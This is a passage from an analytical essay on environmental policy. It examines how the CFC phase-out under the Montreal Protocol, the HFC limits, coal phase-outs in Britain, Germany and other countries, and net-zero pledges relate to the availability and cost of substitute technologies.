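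Switching to the replacement chemicals would cost less than their price suggests, because refrigerant accounts for only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If it were 1% of the price, a tenfold increase in the cost of refrigerant would make the refrigerator 9% more expensive. Equipment makers worried less about this cost than about having time to redesign their products and about machines already in use. DuPont had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only 2.2% of its revenue in 1986. The substitutes were expensive by the tonne, but the phase-out was fairly cheap for the companies and consumers who might have fought it. Maxwell and Briscoe did not expect climate policy to have this advantage, because its costs would fall heavily on particular industries.

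DuPont's new position was also cautious. The company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted ten. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. DuPont supported the treaty partly because it expected American law to be stricter without one. It still maintained in public that the science justified a limit on CFCs but no immediate reduction.

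Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, attributed the treaty partly to events unrelated to technology. In his account, which Dugoua summarises, President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration and approved the agreement. Britain, the most prominent opponent of controls, gave up the presidency of the European Community, and countries that favoured controls took over the negotiations.

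DuPont changed its position again in March 1988. Three senators had asked the company to honour its old pledge and stop making CFCs. Heckert, by then chairman, replied on 4 March that the scientific evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific group whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFC production entirely.

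Nobody had found a cheaper substitute in those three weeks, so the new evidence has to explain the timing. DuPont went further and said that science was the only reason for its decision. Dwight Bedsole, a company spokesman, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, pointing out that DuPont's managers had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would speed up regulation. In their view, the findings accelerated a change the company already expected to profit from.

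### From a 50% cut to a ban

In June 1990 governments agreed in London to phase out CFCs by 2000. Developing countries used few CFCs, but their consumption was growing fast, and they argued that they had not caused the problem. Richer countries set up a fund to help pay for developing countries' transition. By 1991 DuPont wanted faster action on CFCs, and its executives urged the EPA to bring the American deadline forward. In 1992, in Copenhagen, governments brought the CFC deadline for rich countries forward to the start of 1996 and added HCFCs and methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, to the treaty.

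DuPont was much less keen on limits for HCFCs, the products it planned to sell next. HCFCs destroy less ozone than CFCs, and the company hoped they would meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. In January 1990 Bedsole defended HCFCs in testimony to a House subcommittee, warning members to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace CFCs in every use. DuPont argued that even the possibility of restrictions would discourage investment in HCFCs, and that without HCFCs many users would keep using CFCs for longer. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used.

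Some customers then abandoned CFCs faster than DuPont had planned. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. They switched to water-based cleaning or changed production so that the boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont to develop a replacement. The environmental manager of one large electronics company said that "the writing was on the wall" and that the company preferred to move at its own pace. The prospect of a ban thus led customers to find solutions that the chemical companies had no reason to offer. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty.

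### Were the substitutes ready?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that American manufacturers were already moving to safe alternatives, so an international agreement was largely in their interest. Reporting by Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, supports his argument. DuPont identified HFC-134a, which became the leading replacement for CFCs, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after the signing of the Montreal Protocol. Two other candidates, HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, were already in production.

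The availability of substitutes helped make the industry's support possible. Maxwell and Briscoe think the switch was feasible because producers had identified alternatives by the early 1980s, and DuPont probably would not have supported limits if it had nothing to sell. But DuPont already knew about HFC-134a when it gave up its research on substitutes, and when it supported limits a few years later, it still expected the substitutes to cost far more than CFCs. The main change in between was the prospect of regulation.

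Turning a known molecule into a product also took a lot of work. Chemists had known about compounds of the right kind since the 1930s, and they could use the structure of CFCs to identify candidates. CFC-12, for example, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. But manufacturers had to find out how toxic the compounds were, how to make them cheaply in bulk, and how to adapt existing equipment to them. Dugoua describes the substitutes as known compounds that were new to the industry.

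### What patents and articles show

Dugoua's *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025) measured how much of this work came before the treaty and how much after. The published abstract contains the argument but no percentages. The detailed figures come from the working paper, which she dated three days before the journal accepted the article.

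She tracked 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an international safety study of December 1988, and two from histories of the treaty. She searched for every known English name of each molecule in about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one. Few of these patents and articles appeared before 1987, with little upward trend, and far more appeared afterwards.

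A general boom in chemical research could have produced the same pattern. To allow for this, Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 pollutants whose patent and article counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty, and used text analysis to adjust for differences in topic. This method, called difference-in-differences, treats any extra growth in the substitutes' counts as the effect of the treaty. She ended the comparison in 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles because new American rules on the pollutants might have affected later research on them.

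Her second method, a synthetic control, treats the 14 substitutes as a single molecule. It compares them with an average of pollutants, weighted to match the substitutes' record before the treaty as closely as possible.

| Method | Extra patents per year | Extra articles per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after 1987, no comparison group | 30 per molecule (+551%) | 13 per molecule (+594%) |
| Difference-in-differences | 21 per molecule (almost +400%) | 13 per molecule (+576%) |
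| Synthetic control | 84 in total (+135%) | 49 in total (+177%) |

Dugoua's introduction gives the second increase in articles as 500%, while her results section gives 576%. The estimates from the two methods differ more. More than a third of the patents mention several substitutes, and the difference-in-differences method counts such a patent once for each substitute. The synthetic control counts it only once, so its lower figures, which still show research more than doubling, are probably a better guide to how much total research grew.

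The effect becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, a plausible delay given the time research and publication take. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Of the 566 companies that patented work on the substitutes after the treaty, 87% had never patented such work before, although the other 13% produced 57% of the patents.

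A 1983 study estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500–1,000%. If companies expected price rises of that size, a 135% increase in patents means that each 1% rise in price led to 0.14–0.27% more patents. Earlier research on energy prices found responses of 0.06% in the short run and 0.35% in the long run. Patenting therefore increased so much after the treaty mainly because the expected price rise was so large.

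Dugoua also considers whether companies had made their inventions earlier and kept them secret. This would have been difficult because they had to test substitutes with customers, and a competitor working on the same molecule might have patented it first. Once the treaty was signed, any company with a hidden invention had a strong reason to patent it at once. Patents would then have spiked in the following months, but the monthly counts rise gradually. Patenting trends are also broadly similar for companies with and without earlier patents on the substitutes.

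Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and its American competitor Allied applied for some patents that other inventors later cited heavily. They probably had a head start on certain technologies, which fits the applications that Dialogue Earth describes. But most of their patents, and most of the highly cited ones, came from 1989 onwards.

Consumer pressure is another possible explanation, since the ozone hole had made CFCs notorious. But Dugoua identified six substitutes used only in industrial processes that shoppers never see, such as precision cleaning, and patents rose sharply for almost all of them too. She also knows of no government programme that specifically funded research on the substitutes. If she is right, the case is evidence that restrictions can produce innovation, but it provides almost no evidence on whether innovation policy makes restrictions easier to pass.

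The study has some weaknesses. Most of the molecules come from a list that experts drew up after the treaty, so the study may miss earlier research on candidates they had already rejected. The estimates also combine the effect of the 1987 agreement with those of the stricter amendments and the American law that followed. The Ozone Trends Panel reported only six months after the signing, and even without a treaty, companies might have taken its findings as a sign that governments would soon ban CFCs. The evidence that expected limits led to research is therefore stronger than the evidence that this particular treaty did.

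### How a small cut can make a larger one negotiable

Barrett argued that treaties attract wide membership mainly when countries would do much the same without them, and saw the Montreal Protocol as a likely example. Dugoua partly agrees. Companies could make the first cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, using them more efficiently and replacing them in the easiest applications. Only a full phase-out required new chemicals for refrigeration and air conditioning, and in 1987 nobody knew what those would cost. Negotiators failed to agree on a ban that year, as Barrett's theory would predict.

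She adds the assumption that earlier cuts lower the cost of later ones. In the earlier example, the last tonne of a 30% cut costs $60 and the last tonne of a 60% cut costs $120. If governments will accept no more than $60, talks on a 60% cut will fail. But if the work done to meet the first limit halves the $120 cost to $60, the same governments can agree to the 60% cut. In this account, the modest treaty of 1987 made the bans of 1990 and 1992 affordable.

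The first cut has to be binding, because a company that expects to escape the limit has no reason to develop a substitute. Dugoua thinks the trade restrictions were decisive because they gave companies reason to expect that the limits would apply to their competitors too.

This is a convincing explanation of how the bans became feasible, but it is harder to show that governments adopted them because of lower costs. The scientific findings became more alarming over the same years, and that alone could have led governments to demand stricter controls. Maxwell and Briscoe think that political values, science and economic incentives were all necessary.

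Barrett may also be right about the United States in 1987, because DuPont expected strict domestic regulation if there was no treaty, and that would have given American companies a reason to look for substitutes anyway. Dugoua replies that no country had taken a costly step on its own before 1987. They disagree about how much the treaty added to what governments would have done alone. Either could be right even if no cheap substitutes for refrigeration existed before companies expected a limit.

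### Methyl bromide, where substitutes were poor

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and fungi. Strawberry and tomato growers relied on it heavily, and no single alternative worked as well on every crop and soil. Some leading alternatives were toxic enough to face restrictions too. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to phase out methyl bromide by 2005 in rich countries and by 2015 in developing ones.

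They also allowed exemptions for "critical uses" that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Congress had already delayed the domestic ban from 2001 to 2005, and for 2005 the United States still obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 baseline. American exemptions shrank over the following decade, and California's strawberry growers had their last one in 2016. Fumigation of traded goods to keep out foreign pests remains exempt, with no end date.

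Poor substitutes for methyl bromide did not stop governments from adopting a phase-out date, but they made the phase-out much less strict in practice. Growers had to pay for a worse product or accept smaller harvests, whereas refrigerator makers could pass on a small increase in material costs. No dominant producer of methyl bromide had a profitable replacement for which it wanted governments to create a market.

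### HFCs, where substitutes were already on sale

HFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in October 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them in stages. This time substitutes were already on the market, which helped the negotiators. Honeywell and Chemours, the company DuPont had spun off with its refrigerant business in 2015, sold HFOs, which do little harm to ozone or climate. They had developed the best-known HFO largely because a 2006 European Union directive barred the standard HFC from the air conditioning of new car models.

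By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. The treaty's fund has also approved $174.5 million to help 91 poorer countries with the first stage of their plans to cut HFCs.

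The US Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020 with support from both parties, and President Trump signed it. The Act will cut production and consumption of HFCs by about 85% by 2036, according to the California Attorney General. Much of the heating and cooling industry supported it (Bloomberg Law, *Cooling and Heating Groups Sue EPA for ‘Overreach’ in HFC Rule*, 2021). *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) links the unusual agreement between the parties to the fact that companies that make alternative coolants have factories all over the country. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

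The Act caps the total supply of HFCs, which the EPA divides among companies as allowances, and lets the EPA restrict which refrigerants can go into new equipment. In 2023 the Biden administration used this second power to limit the global warming potential of refrigerants in each type of equipment. Global warming potential is the warming from a tonne of a gas compared with that from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Refrigerants in new supermarket systems would have had to stay below 150 or 300, depending on the system's design.

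The Trump administration loosened these rules on 21 May 2026, during its wider rollback of climate policy. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet, lists new limits of 1,400 for supermarket systems and 700 for cold storage warehouses until the old ones return in 2032. The agency expects savings of $976 million by 2050 and argues that the earlier deadlines would have left grocery stores unable to afford equipment. Chemnick reports that EPA's calculation fully counted only the lower purchase price of the older HFC systems.

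The loosened rule leaves the cap on total supply in place, so supermarkets that keep buying HFC equipment will compete with other users for a shrinking quantity of refrigerant. The plumbing and cooling contractors' association PHCC (2026) cites an EPA forecast that the delay will raise American refrigerant prices by 12–24% by 2029. The higher prices will offset some of the supermarkets' savings and raise costs for homeowners who have to recharge an old air conditioner.

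Many manufacturers also objected, because they had already invested in equipment for the stricter limits. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, told Chemnick that the delay punished companies that had invested and rewarded those that had not. DuPont helped set up the alliance's predecessor in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs.

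Five trade associations challenged parts of the new rule in court in June 2026, and the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and 18 states followed in July, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*. But not every company wants stricter limits. Four trade associations whose members depend on refrigeration asked to defend the rule. In November, McKenna (2026) reported in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* that Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer of industrial systems, had sued because it thought the EPA had not loosened the rules enough.

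Companies also judge each restriction by how it affects their own business. HARDI, which represents wholesale distributors of heating and cooling equipment, supported the AIM Act in 2020. It sued the EPA in 2021 for going too far in carrying out the law, and in 2026 it was among the groups that sued to stop the agency from weakening it. Its members wanted a predictable transition, without costly surprises from rules that were stricter or looser than they expected.

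The Act survived a separate constitutional challenge. RMS of Georgia, a refrigerant company, argued that Congress had given the EPA unlimited discretion over who could take part in the HFC market. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in August 2025, and the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Trump administration opposed the request in Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*. The Court declined on 22 June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. The 85% cut therefore remains law, though supermarkets and warehouses have until 2032 to stop buying the older equipment.

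## Coal phase-outs compared across countries

Coal supplied 39% of British electricity in 2012, yet the last British coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024. Coal was much harder to give up than CFCs, which brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue when the company accepted limits on them. Electric Insights' *The UK leads the world in phasing out coal power* (2024) reports that Britain was the fifth country to stop using coal power and the first large one. Wind and solar power became cheap over the same years, but the order of events gives only limited support to the idea that low prices made the phase-out possible.

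### British rules and the price of wind

The first rule that closed many British coal plants was meant to reduce acid rain, not carbon emissions. A European Union directive required owners to choose by the end of 2007 whether to fit equipment that removes sulphur from the exhaust gas. Plants without it could run for only 20,000 hours from 2008 and had to close by the end of 2015. Green and Staffell (2021), in *The contribution of taxes, subsidies and regulations to British electricity decarbonisation*, estimate that the directive closed 11 gigawatts of coal and oil plants.

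The carbon price floor followed on 1 April 2013. Power companies already had to buy permits in the EU carbon market, but a House of Commons Library briefing (Keep 2018) explains that the permit price was too low to drive investment in cleaner power. The government therefore added a tax on top. HM Treasury (2011) planned a combined price of about £16 a tonne in 2013, including an initial tax of £4.94, rising to £30 in 2020. Evans (2016) reported in *The carbon floor price and household energy bills* that the tax alone was £18 by 2016 and that the government had frozen it there until 2020.

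A carbon price raises the cost of coal power more than that of gas power. According to Green and Staffell, a typical coal plant emits about 0.96 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.39, so each £10 on the carbon price adds about £5.60 to the cost of coal power relative to gas. According to *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* (Mayo, 2024), the tax made coal power more expensive than gas in 2015 for the first time since 2010. Gas generation rose from 100 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 143 in 2016. The cheaper substitute for coal at this point was therefore gas, and it was cheaper partly because of an emission restriction.

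Wind power was still expensive. In 2014 the UK government introduced contracts that guarantee new wind and solar farms a fixed price. Carbon Brief's *What UK's record auction for offshore wind means for bills* explains that generators receive the difference when the market price is lower and pay it back when the market price is higher. The government's *Strike prices with Over 1 Gigawatt of Potential Deployment*, a draft from before the first contracts, lists prices of £155 per megawatt-hour for offshore wind, £125 for large solar farms and £100 for onshore wind.

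On 18 November 2015 Amber Rudd, the UK energy secretary, proposed closing all unabated coal plants (those that do not capture their carbon dioxide) by 2025. According to the government's *New direction for UK energy policy*, she would go ahead only if new gas plants could replace them in time. She also promised more support for offshore wind "if, and only if" its costs came down. On her department's blog, she wrote that clean technologies had to be cheap enough to be sustainable on a large scale (DECC's *New direction for UK energy policy* (2015)). But in 2015 she was still hoping that offshore wind would become cheap, and was relying on gas to replace coal.

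The table compares the main dates with the price of offshore wind, in 2012 money. The auction prices come from KPMG's *CfD allocation round two energy update* (2017) and the energy consultancies Wood Mackenzie (for 2019) and Westwood (for 2022). Most of the coal shares come from Mayo, and the 2015 share comes from Yeo's *UK pledges coal phase out by 2025, but uncertainty remains* (2015).

| Date | Event | Offshore wind, per MWh | Coal's share of electricity |
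|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Carbon price floor begins | £155 (draft official price) | 39% (2012) |
| 2015 | Government proposes closure by 2025 | £114–120 | 30% |
| 2017 | Second contract auction | £57.50–74.75 | 7% |
| 2019 | Third contract auction | £40–42 | 2% |
| 2021 | Government moves closure date to 2024 | £40–42 (2019 auction) | 2% |
| 2024 | Last coal plant closes | £37 (2022 auction) | 0% from October |

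Offshore wind first became cheaper than new gas plants in the 2017 auction, and the first subsidy-free projects won contracts in 2019, according to Carbon Brief's *Record-low price for UK offshore wind is four times cheaper than gas*. The 2017 auction came four years after the carbon price floor, two years after the coal announcement and seven years before the last coal plant closed. Its winners were not due to generate power until the early 2020s, when coal supplied only about 2% of electricity, so they had little coal power left to replace. The wind farms that helped replace coal before then were mostly built at much higher prices, with subsidies.

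The UK's 2025 phase-out date may not have closed many plants. Yeo reports that an official scenario from 2014 already had coal falling to 1% of supply by 2025. Paul Ekins, a professor at University College London, said at the time that most of the plants would have closed by then anyway. The date was therefore close to a non-binding restriction, though earlier restrictions and subsidies were a large part of the reason plants were already expected to close. Lempriere, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*, give the date more credit because it gave power companies a decade to plan. The date may also have discouraged owners from reviving old plants when gas prices soared in 2022.

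Offshore wind has since become more expensive. The 2023 auction awarded no offshore wind contracts (Carbon Brief's *UK's record-breaking renewable auction will cut consumer bills*). Prices in the January 2026 auction averaged about £91 (not in 2012 money), up 11% on the previous round (Westwood's *Analysing the record-breaking AR7 offshore wind results*). Coal has not come back, and the government plans to abolish the top-up carbon tax in April 2028 because it says the tax has done its job (cCarbon's *UK government confirms Carbon Price Support will be removed from April 2028*).

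### What cut British emissions

Annual emissions from electricity in Great Britain fell by 109 million tonnes, or about two-thirds, between 2012 and 2019. Each policy's contribution is hard to measure because its effect depends on the others. A carbon tax, for example, cuts emissions much more when there are many coal plants to displace than after most of them have closed. When Green and Staffell added up the effect of each change made alone in 2012, the total was 26% too high. When they instead removed each change from the 2019 system, the total was 29% too low.

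The study used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, to divide credit for emissions cuts among 14 changes to the power system. It simulated all 16,384 combinations of these changes. Each change is credited with the emissions it cuts when added to the others, averaged over every order in which the changes could have happened, so the shares add up exactly to the total cut.

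| Change between 2012 and 2019 | Cut in annual emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Offshore wind | 13 |
| Onshore wind | 10 |
| Coal plants converted to burn biomass | 10 |
| Solar power, and closures under the acid-rain rules | about 13 |
| Other coal closures | 11 |
| Higher carbon prices | about 20 |
| Lower electricity demand | about 19 |
| Changes in fuel prices | 11 |
| Milder, sunnier weather | 2 |

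Green and Staffell give a combined figure of 39 million tonnes for carbon prices and demand. The split in the table comes from their estimate that each extra £1 on the carbon price saved 0.65 million tonnes a year, applied to a price rise of about £30. The fuel figure is the 17 million tonnes saved by cheaper gas minus the 6 million added by cheaper coal.

Wind and solar account for a large part of the fall in emissions but a smaller part of the fall in coal power. In the simulation, new renewables displaced 47 terawatt-hours of fossil power, about a third of it coal. Higher carbon prices displaced 32 terawatt-hours of coal power, about twice as much as the new renewables did, and gas replaced almost all of it.

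This is a way of sharing out credit, and Green and Staffell do not present it as proof of cause. They think the "other coal closures" probably resulted from the carbon price, growing renewable output and a later EU pollution rule. If so, the table understates the effects of both restrictions and renewables.

Falling fuel prices probably made the carbon tax easier to keep. Higher carbon prices added £18 per megawatt-hour, or 40%, to wholesale electricity prices, but cheaper fuel offset most of the increase, so wholesale prices were about the same in 2019 as in 2012. This fits the claim about cheap technology, except that the cheap product was mostly natural gas, and no clean-energy programme had made it cheap.

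### Germany's slower exit

Germany had spent heavily on wind and solar since 2000, but it found coal harder to give up than Britain did. Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019) report in *Prospects for powering past coal* that coal supplied 46% of Germany's electricity and that about half of that coal was mined domestically. German coal plants were 30 years old on average in 2019, while British ones were 47.

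In January 2019 a German government commission recommended ending coal power by 2038, or by 2035 if a review in 2032 allowed it. Its members included coal companies, workers, mining regions, environmental groups and scientists. They also recommended €40 billion in aid for the affected regions, with separate compensation for companies, workers and electricity users. Some of the €40 billion might have come from existing programmes, so the extra cost was unclear.

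The plan closed the oldest plants first. Plants due to shut in 2022 would be 46 years old on average, and those due to shut in 2030 would be 41, the normal lifetime of a German coal plant. Only the last third of the capacity would close early, at an average age of 30 in 2038. Germany was therefore paying a large sum for closures that, until the final stage, would have happened at about the same time anyway because of the plants' age.

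In 2020, Germany's parliament made the 2038 coal phase-out date law. In 2021 the government wanted to bring the date forward to 2030 but did not do so, according to *Powering Past Coal Alliance*, a review for the NewClimate Institute (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026). Experts expect the market to close the plants before 2038 anyway. This expectation may have weakened the case for an earlier legal date. If so, cheaper clean power made a stricter law seem less necessary. The loss of Russian gas in 2022 is another likely reason the date was not brought forward, since it made coal plants more valuable as a reserve.

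### Why closing a plant costs more than not building one

To replace an existing coal plant, clean power has to cost less than running that plant, not less than building and running a new one. Suppose power from a new coal plant costs $80 per megawatt-hour, of which $45 pays for construction and $35 for fuel and upkeep. Solar power at $44, the 2025 world average, is much cheaper than power from the new plant. But it costs more than the $35 needed to run an existing plant, even before adding the cost of batteries to cover the night.

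The age of a country's coal plants matters so much to the politics of a phase-out because owners lose more when they close plants that could have kept running for longer. If power sells for $45 per megawatt-hour and costs $35 to generate, a plant that generates 5 million megawatt-hours a year earns $50 million above its running costs. Closing it five years early costs the owner $250 million, and closing it 30 years early costs $1.5 billion, without discounting future income.

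Cheap wind and solar can reduce this loss by lowering the price at which coal power sells. A carbon price can also reduce it by raising the plant's running cost. In the example, a carbon price of about $10.50 a tonne would eliminate the $10 margin if the price of power stayed the same. Neither cheap renewables nor a carbon price helps miners, or towns that depend on a coal plant for jobs and taxes.

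Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, found that more than half of the countries with phase-out pledges compensate affected workers, companies or regions. The total is over $200 billion, about half of it from international schemes, and only a small share goes directly to workers. Countries with more ambitious pledges pay more. This may be because compensation makes ambitious pledges possible, or because faster closures do more damage. One of the researchers favours the first explanation, saying that the money made phase-outs "politically feasible" (RenewEconomy's *Cost of just transition from coal cheaper than cost of carbon*).

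### Which countries promised to give up coal

Governments launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance at the UN climate talks in 2017. Members in the EU or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, promise to end unabated coal power by 2030, and other members by 2040. Jewell and colleagues compared the first members with other countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal. Of the 30 national governments that had joined, 15 had no coal plants. All members together, including states and cities, had 4.4% of the world's coal capacity. Their pledges would avoid about 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, roughly 1/150 of what the world's existing coal plants were on course to emit.

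Members used and mined less coal, had older plants and were richer. They also scored higher on a 0-to-12 index of how well government functions, which measures transparency, freedom from undue influence and safeguards against corruption. Jewell and colleagues tested these and other characteristics on 68 countries using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The best two-variable model used coal's share of electricity and the government score. Its coefficients imply the following chances of membership.

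| Coal's share of electricity | Government score | Estimated chance of membership |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 93% |
| 50% | 12 | 26% |
| 10% | 8 | 11% |

The share of wind, solar and other non-hydropower renewables was a weak predictor of whether a country joined. Countries with a higher share should have been more likely to join if success with clean power led governments to restrict coal. When 1,013 models were ranked by how well they fitted the data, the highest-ranked model in which this share was statistically significant came 186th. The age of coal plants was also a weak predictor, first reaching significance in the 82nd model, although members' plants were clearly older. With so few members, the regression cannot cleanly separate the effects of so many overlapping characteristics.

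The share of renewables is also only a rough guide to their cost. Vinichenko, Vetier and Jewell (2023) tested cost more directly in *Phasing out coal for 2 °C target requires worldwide replication*. They counted 72 countries with coal pledges, including looser ones made outside the Alliance, and found no systematic link between a country's pledge and its relative cost of coal and renewables. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the simple version of the claim.

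Falling costs do not explain which countries pledged to phase out coal, but they may have helped more countries to do so. Solar panels became cheaper for every country at once, and a comparison between countries cannot detect an effect that all of them share. Vinichenko and colleagues found that pledges had spread to countries with more coal and weaker governments than the countries that pledged early, and that changes within the newer group did not explain the spread. Cheaper alternatives are one possible cause, and international pressure is another.

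However, the later pledges were about as ambitious as the early ones, even though solar and wind costs had fallen in between. Vinichenko and colleagues measured ambition by dividing coal's share of electricity by the number of years until the phase-out date. A country that gets 30% of its power from coal and promises to stop in ten years scores three percentage points a year. The researchers suggest that late joiners benefited from better technology but faced harder political conditions, and that the two effects may have cancelled out.

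By 2026 the Alliance had 65 national governments as members. Their countries produced 11% of the world's coal power in 2025, according to Hoppe and Scheewel. China and India have not joined. Membership is a poor measure of whether a country actually restricts coal. The United States is a member, but its government now supports coal, and the latest national climate plans of New Zealand and Norway, also members, do not mention a coal phase-out. Members have reduced coal's share of their electricity faster on average than non-members, but many were already moving away from coal when they joined.

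Morocco is an exception to the early pattern. It joined the Alliance in 2023, when coal supplied more than 60% of its electricity, and in 2025 it set 2040 as its phase-out date. Hoppe and Scheewel report that experts directly attribute this date to Alliance membership. But the commitment depends on enough international support to help cover the cost of closing Morocco's coal plants.

### Why cheap solar was not enough

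China has some of the cheapest solar and wind power in the world, but this was not enough to put it among the first countries to restrict coal. It accounted for 95% of new coal power construction in 2023, and it generates more coal power than all other countries combined, according to Electric Insights. India's coal generation has doubled in ten years.

One reason is electricity demand, which grew by 116% in China and 90% in India between 2006 and 2016, but by only 1.5% on average in the Alliance's member countries. New wind farms take sales from existing plants when demand is flat, but a country whose demand doubles in a decade can build wind and solar farms very quickly and still use more coal. Jewell and colleagues also put the median age of coal plants at 12 years in China and 14 in India, compared with 33 in member countries, so most Chinese and Indian plants could run for decades more.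 Matching the compensation that other countries offer for closing coal plants would cost China and India $2.4 trillion under a 2°C warming target and $3.2 trillion under a 1.5°C target, according to Crisis Response Journal's *The human cost*.

Plants built now can also make a later restriction less likely. *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum* (Bi, Bauer and Jewell, 2023) combined a model of the world energy system with the statistical pattern of who joins the Alliance. In one scenario, the world's coal capacity fell by 10% between 2020 and 2025, and China became likely to join by 2045. In another, capacity rose by 13% and China stayed out, although its income grew just as fast. The result depends on the early pattern of membership lasting for decades, and Morocco's case already gives some reason to doubt that it will.

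Their simulation also shows that a limit on coal power alone can lose much of its effect. When members stopped burning coal for electricity in the first scenario, coal became cheaper, and other users took up 54% of the amount saved. Most of this extra use was inside member countries, in sectors the Alliance does not cover, such as industry and the production of liquid fuel from coal.

Cheap clean power has probably done more to prevent new coal plants than to close old ones. Vinichenko and colleagues report that by 2022 the world's pipeline of planned coal plants was about half its 2017 size and less than a quarter of its size ten years before. The decline extended well beyond countries with phase-out pledges, which is consistent with investors comparing the full cost of a new coal plant with that of a solar or wind farm. Governments can more easily protect existing plants. Jewell and colleagues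 warn that governments influenced by the coal industry may respond to cheaper competition with subsidies and favourable rules for coal, as some post-Soviet countries have done.

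## What the record of net-zero pledges shows, 2019 to 2021

Most countries that have promised net zero did so between 2019 and 2021, and about twice as many have made that promise as have promised to give up coal. Van Coppenolle, Blondeel and Van de Graaf (2022), in *Reframing the climate debate*, counted 24 countries that had a net-zero target or were considering one at the end of 2018. By the end of 2021 there were almost 150, and they produced 89% of the world's carbon emissions. By comparison, women's suffrage took more than 60 years to spread from New Zealand to half the world's countries.

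The 2019 to 2021 wave of pledges followed a decade of falling prices for solar panels and batteries. That timing suggests that governments commit to cutting emissions once they can afford the technology, though some countries made pledges long before it was cheap. New Zealand, Norway and Costa Rica promised carbon neutrality in 2007, Iceland in 2008 and the Maldives in 2009. Countries could make these early pledges without cheap solar panels at home because the pledges relied heavily on offsets, which are emission cuts or removals that a country or company pays for elsewhere and counts against its own emissions.

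### Who pledged, and when

Most of the dates below come from Van Coppenolle and colleagues.

| Government | Date | Target year | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Late 2018 | 2050 | European Commission proposes the target |
| United Kingdom | June 2019 | 2050 | Parliament approves a change to the law |
| China | September 2020 | 2060 | President Xi announces the target at the UN |
| Japan and South Korea | Late 2020 | 2050 | Both announce targets soon after China |
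| United States | November 2020 | 2050 | Joe Biden wins the presidency after campaigning on the target |
| India | November 2021 | 2070 | Prime Minister Modi announces the target at the COP26 climate talks |

These governments promised different things. The British, EU and American targets cover all greenhouse gases, while China, Japan and South Korea promised carbon neutrality, which leaves out gases such as methane. India made its target conditional on $1 trillion of climate finance from rich countries. Only ten countries chose dates later than 2050, but they produce about 55% of emissions from all countries with targets, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

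The number of pledges rose in bursts, often around international meetings. The Climate Ambition Alliance, whose members aim for net zero carbon dioxide by 2050, started at a UN summit in September 2019 with 66 national governments. By December 2020, 127 countries had made some form of commitment. A few days before COP26, India and Mexico were the only G20 members without a target, according to the British think tank ECIU's *Net zero targets are becoming mainstream in G20 governments and business* (2021).

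Companies also pledged to reach net zero. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2022) found net-zero targets at 417 of the world's 2,000 or so largest listed companies in December 2020 and at 702 in June 2022. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) used a different sample of about 2,000 companies, mostly from high-emitting sectors, and found that the number with long-term net-zero commitments rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024.

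### British estimates of the cost

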